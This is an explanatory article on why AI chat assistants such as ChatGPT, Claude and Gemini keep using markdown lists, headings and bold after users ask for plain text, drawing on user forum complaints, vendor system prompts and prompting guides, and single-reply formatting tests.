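# AI assistants that keep formatting their answers after being told not to

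## What counts as ignoring a no-formatting instruction

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to format their answers with headings, bulleted lists and bold text. Some users do not want this. A novelist may want paragraphs, and a developer may be sending the answers to a text-message service, where the formatting turns into stray symbols. A no-formatting instruction is a request to write plain text, or to use no lists, headings or bold. Assistants often follow it, but sometimes they format anyway, either immediately or after several replies without formatting.

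An assistant ignores a no-formatting instruction when it keeps formatting its answers after someone has asked it not to. If it uses bullet points for a recipe when nobody has mentioned layout, it is following its default, which may be annoying but isn't disobedient.

### Markdown, messages and turns

The layout comes from markdown, a notation that John Gruber published in 2004 so that people could write formatted text with ordinary keyboard characters. A # at the start of a line marks a header, a hyphen or an asterisk marks a list item, and double asterisks around a word make it bold. A language model produces only characters, so an answer about basil might leave the model like this:

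```
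## Keeping basil alive indoors

- **Light:** at least six hours a day
- **Water:** when the top of the soil is dry
```

A chat app hides the symbols and shows a large title above two bulleted lines, each starting with a bold word. An app that doesn't convert the symbols shows the text exactly as it appears above. In prose, the same answer would be "Basil needs at least six hours of light a day, and water when the top of the soil is dry."

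OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, made markdown the default "unless otherwise specified". OpenAI gave that default its lowest level of authority, so under the spec even a hint from the user could override it, and an explicit ban clearly would.

A model receives a conversation as a list of messages. An app's developer can put a system prompt at the top, meant to govern everything after it, such as "You answer questions for a bank's customers. Reply in plain text." User messages and the assistant's replies then alternate, and each user message and its reply make up one turn. For each new reply, the model usually receives the whole list again, including its own earlier replies, so an instruction from turn 1 is still in the model's input at turn 6.

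### Where a chat model's habits come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The collection contains a lot of markdown, because GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit have all used it, as Freeburg noted in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026). There is no public estimate of how much of the collection is markdown.

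The evidence conflicts on whether base models format a lot. Freeburg had the base and tuned versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write on ten essay topics, and counted 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words from the base model against 5 in about 9,200 from the tuned one. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred instead that base models mostly write plain text. They removed everything except the markdown elements from models' outputs and trained a classifier to guess which of four models had produced each one. It was right 77.7% of the time for tuned models but only 38.5% for base models. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. But four base models that all formatted in the same way would also be hard to tell apart, so Freeburg's direct count is the better evidence, though it is thin.

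Next, the developer fine-tunes the base model on questions paired with good replies, and the model learns to imitate the replies, including their style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different makers on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This result covers style in general, but there is no obvious reason layout would be an exception.

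The next stage is training against a reward model. People or another AI judge competing answers, the reward model learns to predict those judgements as a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judges like tidy lists, answers with lists score higher. Freeburg asserts that human judges like them but doesn't measure it, and the Llama count shows that a developer's tuning as a whole can also reduce formatting.

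For some instructions, a short program can replace the reward model. "Use no commas" is a verifiable constraint because a program can look for commas and give the reward only if it finds none. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constraints serve as both test questions and training signal. A program can detect a line that starts with #, which marks a heading in Markdown, about as easily as a comma.

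### Three ways to fail

The clearest failure is formatting in the first reply. The instruction comes right before that reply, so the length of the conversation can't be the cause.

Partial obedience is harder to classify. An assistant may drop the headers but keep the bold, or replace bullets with numbered lines. Such an answer fails a pass-or-fail check but shows an improvement in a count of formatting features. Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the models in Freeburg's essay test, produced 5.36 markdown features per 1,000 words when free to format and 0.9 when told to write prose only. That lower average could reflect a trace of bold in most of the ten essays, or nine clean essays and one that ignored the instruction outright.

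Reversion is a return to default formatting after at least one reply that obeyed, and it happens within a single conversation. Drift is a fall in the share of obedient replies as conversations get longer, which shows up only across many conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, reports that accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns, even when the model had only one constraint to follow.

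A model can return to formatting its replies without becoming more likely to do so as the conversation goes on. If each reply has a one in twenty chance of being formatted, at turn 2 as at turn 40, most users who notice a formatted reply will have seen unformatted ones before it, and it will look to them as though the assistant forgot the instruction.

### One conversation, several failure rates

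In an invented example, a user planning a vegetable garden asks about soil and tells the assistant not to use lists, headers or bold for the whole conversation. The user then asks five more questions. The replies at turns 1, 2 and 3 are plain paragraphs. At turn 4, the user asks which of three composts to buy, and the assistant answers with a bulleted list whose items begin in bold. The reply at turn 5 is unformatted again, and the reply at turn 6 is a paragraph with one bold word.

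| What the scorer counts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three bans, in each reply | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| Each reply, all bans together | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| The last reply only | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| The conversation as a whole | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Had the user stopped after turn 5, scoring the last reply only would have given a failure rate of zero.

Published tests differ in these ways. Xu and colleagues score only the final reply, and a task passes only if that reply meets every constraint. On their program-checked tasks, 14 models passed 25.1% of tasks on average and met 37.5% of the individual constraints. Another model wrote the earlier replies in advance, so they contain none of the tested model's own mistakes. This kind of test can show that a model disobeys an instruction late in a conversation, but not that it obeyed at first and then reverted.

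Scoring the whole conversation creates a different problem by penalizing length. If a model obeys in 95% of replies, and each slip is independent of the others, its probability of completing six turns without a slip is $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$, and its probability of completing fifty is $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$. The failure rate rises from 26% to 92% even though the model has not drifted. A claim of drift therefore needs a measure like per-turn accuracy, which is the share of conversations in which the reply at a given turn meets every constraint then in force. For this model, it would stay at 95% from the first turn to the last.

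### When the instruction itself is unclear

People often disagree about what violates a no-formatting instruction. A list typed with hyphens contains only plain characters, and people wrote such lists in emails long before markdown existed, so it is unclear whether an instruction to use plain text forbids them. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), which uses an AI judge to check whether translations keep the formatting of the original, strictly defines plain text as having no markdown, headings, lists or code fences. The scoring in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) is far looser. Its instruction asks for plain text with no HTML tags or markup, but the score counts only HTML emphasis tags, so a reply made of ten hyphenated bullets would get full marks.

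More specific wording removes most of this doubt. Sun and colleagues asked for plain text with no italics, bold, lists, markdown or HTML. The no-list instruction in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) bans "dashes to create lists" along with bullets and numbers.

A paragraph that runs "First, ... Second, ... Third, ..." is a grey area under a "no lists" instruction, because it has the content of a list without the layout. *How Language Models Choose Sides* identifies numbered sections by lines that begin with a number and a full stop, so such a paragraph counts as prose. That seems fair when the user objects only to list symbols. A user who dislikes the choppy feel of lists would consider the paragraph a dodge, and would have to mention that dislike in the instruction.

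Code blocks are harder to judge. Markdown marks off a block of code with a line of three backticks above and below it, and many chat apps show the block in its own box. Taken literally, a ban on markdown covers the backticks too, but a user who later asks for a Python script would probably welcome the box. Researchers also differ on whether to count code blocks. Sun and colleagues include them among their six markdown elements, while Freeburg counts only headings, bullets, bold and numbered lists. An otherwise plain reply with a script in a code block would therefore break the instruction only by Sun and colleagues' count.

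It can also be unclear how long a ban lasts. "Answer in plain text", typed at turn 1, could mean this answer or every answer. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, an instruction applies until a later message of equal authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When in doubt, the model should lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026 and dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). But Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the ranking of instructions stayed fundamentally the same.

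By that standard, the gardener's ban was still in force at turn 4, since asking which compost to buy is not asking for a list. If the gardener had asked for a table, the assistant would have been right to provide one. It is unclear whether the ban would then apply again at turn 5, so anyone designing a test that includes such requests should state in advance whether it does.

### The rival explanations

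Suppose the assistant did break the ban. Four explanations compete, and more than one of them may be true.

The most discussed explanation is a reward-learned prior, a tendency to format that the model acquires in reward training. The tendency is present whatever the instruction, and sometimes overrides it. If this explanation is right, we would expect the failure in first replies as well as later ones.

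Pretraining could also cause this behavior without a reward model. A model trained on many explanations written in markdown may use markdown whenever it explains something. Freeburg's base-model count is consistent with this, although nobody had told that model to stop formatting.

The cause may instead lie in the context, the text the model reads before replying. The instruction may lose influence as it becomes a small and distant part of a long conversation, or the app may have cut it out. In its 2025 text, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, possibly without the user knowing. The model may also imitate its own earlier replies, so that one formatted reply leads to more. In either case, the first replies should follow the instruction better than later ones. Forgetting alone is probably not a sufficient explanation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure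 in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), a test on research proposals, models restated their constraints with 97.3% accuracy and still often broke them.

The simplest explanation for the formatting is that the prompt is unclear or contradicts itself. For example, a system prompt may include a ban on lists in its first line and a request for "the top five options, one per line" in its tenth. In that case, a clearer prompt should fix the failure without any change to the model.

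## User reports and the vendors' own documents

People have complained about ignored formatting instructions since at least GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Their forum posts are good evidence that the failure happens in ordinary use, even to people who state the instruction plainly and repeat it. The posts are a poor guide to how often it happens, because users whose instructions are followed have little reason to post. Formatting probably also makes up a larger share of complaints than of actual failures to follow instructions, because a bold heading is visible at a glance, while a user may not notice for weeks that an assistant is ignoring a request to double-check its sums.

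### Complaints from users

A GPT-4o user started the thread *Chatgpt refuses to format responses correctly* on OpenAI's forum. The user had told ChatGPT to never use bold, numbered sections or lists, to always use plain formatting, and to sound conversational. These rules were in its custom instructions, a settings box whose text applies to every chat. ChatGPT kept producing numbered lists with bold headings, and often bolded words within the text. When the user reminded it not to use bold, it apologised and used bold in the same reply.

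The length of the conversation can't explain that last reply, since the reminder came right before it. ChatGPT could still have been imitating earlier replies in the chat, several of which were full of bold text. The apology shows that the reminder affected what ChatGPT wrote, but not how it formatted the text. In Kruthof's test on research proposals, models similarly restated their constraints accurately and broke them anyway.

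The same user wrote that the trouble had started that week and that GPT-4o had been "perfect" before. If that is right, the instructions stayed the same and something changed at OpenAI, perhaps the model or the system prompt. But the user didn't post GPT-4o's replies from before and after for comparison, and the one person who answered said only that they had the same issue.

*GPT-4o Markdown Output Issue* includes the user's whole system prompt, which makes the complaint easier to judge. The prompt contained the lines "Do NOT use markdown. Output must be in plain text only." Sections labelled Output Format, Examples and Notes followed, written mostly as lines that start with a hyphen. One of those lines was a request for "short sentences or bullet points in plain text". The prompt therefore banned markdown while using its list notation and explicitly allowing bullets.

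The user reported that the first reply was mostly free of markdown but later ones were "filled with markdown". This suggests reversion, although some of the markdown may have been hyphenated bullets, which the prompt allowed. The user had also tried phrasing the request only as a ban and only as a positive instruction, but neither worked.

One commenter blamed the prompt's layout, rewrote the prompt as ordinary paragraphs, and demonstrated the result. The rewrite also dropped the permission to use bullet points, so either change could have caused any improvement. The demonstration also had no earlier conversation, while the user's trouble began with the second reply. The commenter seems to have known about this weakness, and warned that the latest GPT-4o models would not follow instructions for long as the conversation grew.

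A ChatGPT user in *The Battle Against Numbered Lists* told ChatGPT "in five ways" in the custom instructions not to make lists and to write continuously, but it ignored this after three messages. A ban on lists typed into the chat lasted "a message or two". Distance from the instruction alone would not explain the shorter duration, because the typed ban was closer to the next reply. Perhaps the user typed it only after lists had appeared, which would have given the model examples to imitate. But these are rough figures from memory, and the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

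Another participant in that thread gave up on instructions and suggested using a developer setting to make the model very unlikely to write the digit 1, so that it wouldn't start a numbered list. This would probably work whatever causes the formatting, but it would also interfere with writing dates and prices.

Assistants can also leave out formatting that users ask for. In *The Formatting Issues of Gemini 2.5*, a post on Google's developer forum, RandomGuy described a system prompt that asked for a bold title line above every answer. Gemini 2.5 included the title in the first few replies, then began to omit it. RandomGuy rewrote the prompt repeatedly but still put the chance of getting the right format at 1 in 20. A tendency to add formatting can't explain this case.

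A respondent on the forum said that the model treats the conversation history as a pattern to follow, and that the pattern sometimes breaks. This could explain why the model kept omitting titles after it first left one out, but not why it left out the first, since several correct replies in a row should have made another more likely. The respondent recommended giving examples, reminding the model every few turns, and moving the rule into the system prompt, although RandomGuy had apparently put it there already. RandomGuy didn't report whether any of this helped.

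These four complaints concern models from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Breunig (2026) made a different complaint in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 terrible writers because they "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets". Breunig describes their paragraphs as short, curt points packed together. A program that looks for list symbols would pass such a paragraph, but a user who had asked for prose because lists feel choppy would be no better off.

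Breunig partly blamed the system prompt in Anthropic's Claude apps, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason. That is a plausible guess, but Breunig did not compare replies written with and without the prompt.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-5

In its prompting guide for GPT-5, a model it released in August 2025, OpenAI writes that the model follows instructions "with surgical precision". It also warns that, occasionally, adherence to markdown instructions in the system prompt "can degrade over the course of a long conversation". It suggests repeating a markdown instruction every three to five user messages, which it says has led to consistent adherence.

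The passage most naturally means that GPT-5 returns to plain text, not bullet points, when it stops following an instruction like the guide's sample. OpenAI doesn't describe those replies, but the sample asks GPT-5 to use markdown where it suits the content, for instance for code, lists and tables. In OpenAI's API, which lets developers' programs send messages to the model, GPT-5 writes its final answers without markdown by default, because some developers' apps can't display it.

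A reward-learned bias toward markdown can't explain why GPT-5 stops following its instruction to use markdown, because that bias would have helped it comply. Imitation doesn't fit well either, since a conversation that began in markdown would supply markdown to imitate. A simpler explanation for both GPT-5 and the GPT-4o complaints is that the instruction has less effect as the conversation grows, and the model returns to its default. Training may well have produced GPT-5's plain default too, so the warning doesn't rule out a role for reward. But a late return to bullets is not, by itself, evidence that the model has learned a bias toward bullets.

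The default also depends on the product. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made markdown the general default, but GPT-5 in the API wrote plain text by default. If a user doesn't say whether they were using ChatGPT or the API, it's unclear what a "return to default" would look like.

OpenAI's advice to repeat the instruction matches what the respondent on Google's forum told RandomGuy. A reminder puts the instruction back near the end of the model's input, which should help if distance is the problem. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and its evidence concerns instructions about markdown in a model that leaves it out by default, so reminders may not work equally well for a ban. A reminder didn't work for the GPT-4o user who got an apology in bold, although tests over long conversations are a better guide to the average effect.

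The prompt may also be at fault. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide warns that contradictory or vague prompts can do more damage with GPT-5 than with other models, because GPT-5 puts effort into trying to reconcile the contradictions. A developer can create such a contradiction by copying another of the guide's tips into a prompt that bans lists. For GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting, the guide recommends having the model begin its final answer with a brief summary of its thinking, "for example via a bullet point list".

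### The clause in Claude's system prompts

Anthropic publishes system prompts that it uses in its Claude apps, including the 16 April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 (*System Prompts*, 2026). Under that prompt, if a user explicitly asks for minimal formatting, or for no bullet points, headers, lists or bold, Claude "should always format its responses without these things as requested".

Anthropic had already used the clause before April, in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Later prompts vary. Anthropic keeps the prompts in English on the foreign-language pages of its documentation, and the clause appears word for word on the Korean page for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). The November prompt on the Indonesian page for Opus 4.7, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), has a shorter version. The formatting rules in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus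 5* (2026), from the same day, don't include it. Neither do the Fable 5 rules that Breunig compared with those for 5.1, using a leaked copy of the 5.1 prompt.

| Prompt | Clause on explicit requests | When Claude may otherwise use lists |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Yes | If asked, or if lists are essential for clarity |
| Fable 5 | No | If asked, or if lists are essential for clarity |
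| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Yes | If asked, or if lists help with clarity |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | Yes, in fewer words | If asked, or if lists are essential for clarity |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | No | If asked, or if lists help with clarity |

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that one can often read a system prompt as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do". Read that way, the clause is an admission that Claude used to format its answers after users had told it not to.

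That may be right, but there are other reasons to include such a sentence. The surrounding rules let Claude use lists when the content calls for them, which could conflict with a user's ban. The sentence settles that conflict in the user's favour, which would be sensible even if Claude had never disobeyed. Anthropic may also simply have carried the sentence over, since the wording in Fable 5.1's prompt is identical to that in April's prompt for Opus 4.7.

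The clause's absence from the Fable 5 prompt is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic could have dropped it because Fable 5 didn't need it and restored it when Fable 5.1 did. Someone could also have cut it while shortening the prompt, and someone else could have noticed and put it back. Breunig also saw two possible explanations for another line in the Fable 5.1 prompt, which asks Claude to avoid the word "honestly". He thought that either the habit was hard to remove by training or Anthropic had recorded the problem too late to train it away.

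Anthropic also states that updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, so a developer who builds a text-message service on Claude has to write the clause themselves. Even in the apps, it may be unclear whether the clause covers code blocks. It names bullet points, headers, lists and bold "and so on", while Anthropic says it uses the system prompt to encourage Claude to always provide code snippets in markdown.

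Anthropic doesn't publish everything that the model receives, so the clause's absence from the published Opus 5 prompt doesn't prove that the model wasn't given it. In 2025, Willison had to rely on leaked text for the instructions about Claude's tools. In September 2026, he asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt no longer mentioned, and the model described when it would use the tool.

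All four published 2026 prompts in the table mention a second measure, the long-conversation reminder, which Anthropic appends to the end of a user's message. In the April prompt, Anthropic says the reminder is meant to help Claude "remember its instructions over long conversations". Anthropic concedes a problem more plainly here than in the formatting clause, since it would have little reason to build a reminder if Claude followed its instructions equally well at any length. But the reminder concerns instructions in general, and the prompts don't include its wording or the length at which Anthropic sends it. It is also unclear whether "its instructions" includes a ban that the user typed at turn 1 or only Anthropic's own rules.

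Developers can send their own reminders, and Anthropic recently built a feature for this. *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, the Japanese edition of Anthropic's guide to prompting Fable 5.1, describes a system message that lasts for only one turn. The developer adds a new copy each turn, and the API hides the old copies from the model once a new user message arrives, so the reminders don't pile up in its input. Anthropic's examples cover tool use, but a developer could presumably use the same kind of message to say "no lists, headers or bold".

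### Asking for prose instead of forbidding markdown

Anthropic also advises developers on how to phrase the instruction. Its main recommendation, in *Prompting best practices*, a general guide to its current models, is to describe the wanted result. Instead of "Do not use markdown in your response", the guide suggests "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs."

The guide also suggests having Claude write its prose inside tags whose name describes the text wanted, such as "smoothly_flowing_prose_paragraphs". Removing markdown from the prompt may also help, because the style of the prompt can influence the style of the reply. The commenter in the GPT-4o thread reached the same diagnosis. If it is correct, many system prompts weaken their own formatting bans, since developers tend to write rules as bulleted lists under headings.

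Anthropic's guide also recommends giving a reason for an instruction. In its example, a ban on ellipses is improved by explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. The equivalent for the text-message service would be to explain that customers will see every asterisk. Breunig noticed that Anthropic did something similar in its own Fable 5.1 prompt. The Fable 5 prompt discouraged bullets without explanation, but the new one keeps formatting out of friendly or emotional chats on the grounds that it makes them feel more formal.

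Anthropic publishes no measurements with this advice, and says only that the prompt's style "might influence" the reply's. The GPT-4o user reported that positive wording failed too, though that was a different company's model. Anthropic doesn't strictly follow the advice itself. Its sample instruction for reducing markdown contains "DO NOT" and "NEVER" in capitals, and has asterisks around the words "bold" and "italics". Its recommended instruction for getting equations in plain text combines positive requests with a ban on markup notation.

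That sample instruction is also much weaker than a ban on all formatting, since it allows code blocks, simple headings, and lists of "truly discrete items". It would suit someone who finds Claude's reports too fragmented, but the customers of the text-message service would still sometimes see stray symbols.

By late 2026, Anthropic was warning that the sample instruction "can suppress structure the content needs" on Fable 5.1, which uses less bold and fewer headings and lists than earlier models. In the Fable 5.1 guide, Anthropic explains that earlier models used too many bullets and too much bold in chat, and that many developers wrote rules to limit both. Anthropic advises developers who still have those rules to delete them or replace them with a shorter one.

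The warning assumes that Fable 5.1 responds to anti-formatting rules, since a rule the model ignored could not suppress formatting. According to Anthropic, the model's problem is too little structure. A developer who wrote a strict formatting ban for an older model may now get long, unbroken text where a short list would have been clearer.

Still, Anthropic's replacement rule covers explicit requests. It allows lists when the user asks for them or when they help with clarity, but requires Claude to leave out bullet points, headers, lists and bold whenever someone explicitly asks for minimal formatting. Anthropic evidently treats a model's default formatting and how well it follows instructions as separate matters, and the distinction also matters when comparing complaints about two models. If one model formats 80% of its answers when nobody mentions layout, another formats 20%, and a ban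 has no effect on either, users of the first will see four times as many violations. Complaints could therefore fall after a release like Fable 5.1 even if the new model were no better at following the instruction.

Anthropic's overview of model-specific guides lists "system prompt adherence in chatbots" among the ways in which Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, differs from Haiku 4.5. The entry doesn't specify whether adherence got better or worse, or whether formatting is involved, but it suggests that Anthropic still considered the subject worth developers' attention in late 2026.

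### The em dash announcement and the GPT-6.2 guide

OpenAI has announced a fix for a closely related problem, in which ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users tried to get rid of them. In November 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that if users told ChatGPT in their custom instructions not to use em dashes, it "finally does what it's supposed to do". Many readers had come to treat the em dash, a long dash used like a comma or a bracket, as a sign of AI writing.

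Altman's use of the word "finally" was an admission that ChatGPT had disobeyed a simple, explicit instruction about style, and that OpenAI knew. He gave no success rate and did not explain what OpenAI had changed. Tests on single replies have since measured how often em dashes appear despite such bans, and they are a better basis for judging the fix than the announcement.

A model that stops using em dashes when told to may still write lists. Both bans go against a habit of the model, and both concern characters that a program can easily find. But a model can usually replace an em dash with a comma and leave the rest of the sentence alone, while avoiding a list requires planning the answer differently from the start, with sentences that connect the items. The announcement shows that OpenAI considered at least one complaint of this kind worth fixing, though it may have used a method that works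 only for a single character.

*Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide for its newer GPT-6.2 models, contains no warning about markdown or about formatting instructions that wear off in long conversations. Its advice on writing style is mostly about concision and making the final answer understandable on its own. OpenAI may have solved the problem, found it too rare to mention, or left it out because the guide's prompting advice covers only writing style, task completion, coding and web page design.

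OpenAI's earlier guide, for GPT-5, also contained no warning about unwanted bullets or bold, although users of GPT-4o had complained about both on the company's own forum. A vendor's guide can confirm that a problem exists, but the vendor can easily leave a problem out, so a missing warning is weak evidence that there is no problem.

The GPT-6.2 guide describes a change that could matter more. Developers can put instructions in a special field of OpenAI's API, and from GPT-6.2 onwards the API places the contents of that field after the conversation. A ban on markdown in that field would come just before each new reply, much like a reminder at every turn.

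However, OpenAI recommends the field only for guidance about the current request. It tells developers to put reusable instructions in a message at the beginning, so that its servers can reuse earlier processing of that text. A developer who follows this advice puts a standing ban on formatting as far as possible from the latest reply. OpenAI doesn't discuss how either position affects formatting, so a developer with a text-message service would have to try both.

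## Tests on single replies

The cleanest way to test whether a habit learned in training overrides a no-formatting instruction is to put the instruction and the task in one message, with no earlier conversation that could explain a failure.

### Twelve models writing essays

Freeburg tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek in February and March 2026. The models wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, once with no formatting instruction and once with an instruction to "Write in flowing prose paragraphs only", followed by a ban on markdown, headers, bullet points, bold and lists. Freeburg counted the markdown features and em dashes in about 240,000 words of output.

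With the instruction, eleven of the twelve models produced no markdown, and the other, Claude Haiku 3.5, cut its markdown by more than 80%. The table gives the counts per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

| Model | Markdown, no instruction | Markdown, prose only | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
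| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 0.9 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 0 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Eleven of twelve" slightly overstates the effect of the instruction, because GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used no markdown even when they were free to. The other nine used markdown by default and stopped completely when told to. One of them is GPT-4o, whose users complained on OpenAI's forum that it would not stop making lists.

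So a strong version of the reward-learned prior, in which the model formats no matter what it is told, is wrong for these models on this task. A weaker version could still be right, because an instruction not to format is easy to follow in an essay. People normally write essays in paragraphs, and even GPT-4.1, which formatted the most, added only about six markdown features to each one, which a title and five section headings would account for.

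### Why users can still see lists

The sample is too small to rule out occasional failures. The nine models wrote 83 essays under the ban, with only three from Gemini 2.5 Pro because of Google's rate limits. Zero failures in 83 essays is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. For any one model with ten essays and no failures, the rate could be as high as 26%.

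Even a low rate of violations would produce complaints. If a model formats 2% of its replies despite instructions not to, someone who asks it 50 questions has a 64% chance of seeing at least one violation.

Freeburg's set-up also differs from what the complaints describe in several ways that might matter. The ban appeared right beside the task, while the forum users had mostly put theirs in custom instructions or a system prompt. The models wrote one reply each time, so the test can't detect reversion or drift. None of the tasks involved product recommendations or installation steps, which most people would write as a list.

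Models do much worse when the task more strongly invites formatting. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) asked nine models for markdown documents containing code examples. When the prompt didn't say whether to use an outer code block, the models put the whole document inside one in 36.9% of replies. When the prompt told them not to, they still did so in 19.0%.

Freeburg's test included four of those nine models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and they produced no markdown under the ban. The 19% is an average, so a few models that did badly could account for much of it. It also concerns a ban on one markdown device in a reply that was supposed to contain markdown, which is easier to get wrong than "no lists". But it shows that a formatting ban can fail often in a single reply, even without a long conversation.

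The strength of the default probably explains part of the difference. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this for forbidden words. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to complete prompts such as "Spill the ___" with one word, while the instruction forbade the obvious answer, "beans". Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the obvious word with no ban, and then sampled 16 answers under the ban for each of 2,500 prompts. The results fit this curve:

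$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when it would seldom have used the word without the ban ($P_0$ below 0.2), and in 44% when it would nearly always have used it ($P_0$ of 0.8 or more). Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

If layout works the same way, essays sit near the bottom of the curve and a request for the five best laptops sits near the top. A formatting habit would then cause problems mainly where it is already strong. This wouldn't show where the habit came from, because $P_0$ measures the default, which both pretraining and reward training shape.

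Rana's test is also unusually harsh. Banning "beans" leaves no good one-word answer, whereas almost any list can be rewritten as a decent paragraph. *Don't Say It!* (2026) is a fairer comparison. It uses the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying certain related words, so the model has many ways to obey. Without any ban, the open model gpt-oss-20b avoided the forbidden words in 24.7% of its descriptions. With the ban, it avoided them in 82.5%, and in 92.3% when it could reason before answering. Bans on words therefore mostly work, and they work better when the model can plan its answer. Planning might also help a model turn a list into paragraphs, although the Taboo test doesn't cover that.

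### Em dashes that survive a ban

Freeburg's prose-only instruction didn't mention em dashes, so the dashes left in GPT-4.1's essays didn't break it. In a further run on four models, Freeburg added the sentence "Do not use em dashes." Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 8.66 per 1,000 words when dashes were allowed to 1.57, and GPT-4.1's fell from 11.51 to 3.86, or almost four dashes in a typical essay. In essays with a target length of 5,000 words, GPT-4.1's rate under the ban was 6.97.

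Here the model used dashes in its first reply, although the ban on them was right beside the task. This shows that a style habit can override an explicit instruction even under conditions where the same model drops headings and bullets entirely. A dash takes only a brief lapse mid-sentence, and a 1,000-word essay has dozens of places for one, whereas starting a list in an essay written in paragraphs takes a deliberate choice.

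In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's announcement of new ChatGPT settings, Simo, like Altman, admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes ignored such a ban, and promised that it would follow custom instructions more reliably with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4's clean result is consistent with that promise, but in the same run the model wrote only 0.75 dashes per 1,000 words without a ban, so OpenAI may have weakened the habit without making the model any better at obeying. Freeburg also ran the test through the API with the ban in the user's message, so it didn't test ChatGPT's custom instructions.

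### Are em dashes leftover markdown?

Freeburg argues that the surviving dashes are a remnant of markdown. The em dash has no function in markdown, but a hyphen starts a list item and a row of three hyphens draws a dividing line. On this account, a model that has read a great deal of markdown learns to mark boundaries with dashes. When someone forbids lists and headings, the model still marks boundaries, but with the em dash, the one kind of dash that is normal in prose.

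Some of the data support this. Models that format more also tend to use more dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57 across Freeburg's twelve models. Claude Opus 4.6 is the most suggestive case, because it almost stopped using dashes under an instruction that never mentioned them. But that instruction asked for "flowing" prose, which could explain the drop on its own, since dashes interrupt sentences.

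The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is evidence against the theory that training on markdown makes a model overuse em dashes. It wrote plenty of markdown but only 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, compared with an average of 3.23 per 1,000 in Freeburg's sample of eight published human essays.

Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, attributes the habit to old books instead. GPT-3.5 didn't overuse em dashes, while GPT-4o used roughly ten times as many as its predecessor. Goedecke suggests that between the two models, AI companies scanned large numbers of print books, many of them from the late 1800s and early 1900s, when writers used more dashes. The increase after GPT-3.5 is also a problem for Freeburg's explanation, because GPT-3.5 was presumably trained on plenty of markdown.

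But the old books can't explain the size of the effect. Goedecke estimates that they contain about 30% more em dashes than modern prose, far short of ten times as many. In the punctuation study that Goedecke cites, dash use peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used dashes at three times that rate.

Reward training could explain why models use so many em dashes. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Sam Altman told an interviewer that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that "now I think we have too many". This is a single remark about one company, but it's the most direct evidence anyone has offered about the cause. Goedecke also checked whether the raters' English might be responsible, since OpenAI hired many of them in Kenya and Nigeria. That explanation looks unlikely, because em dashes made up 0.022% of words in a collection of Nigerian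 English, about a tenth of the usual rate.

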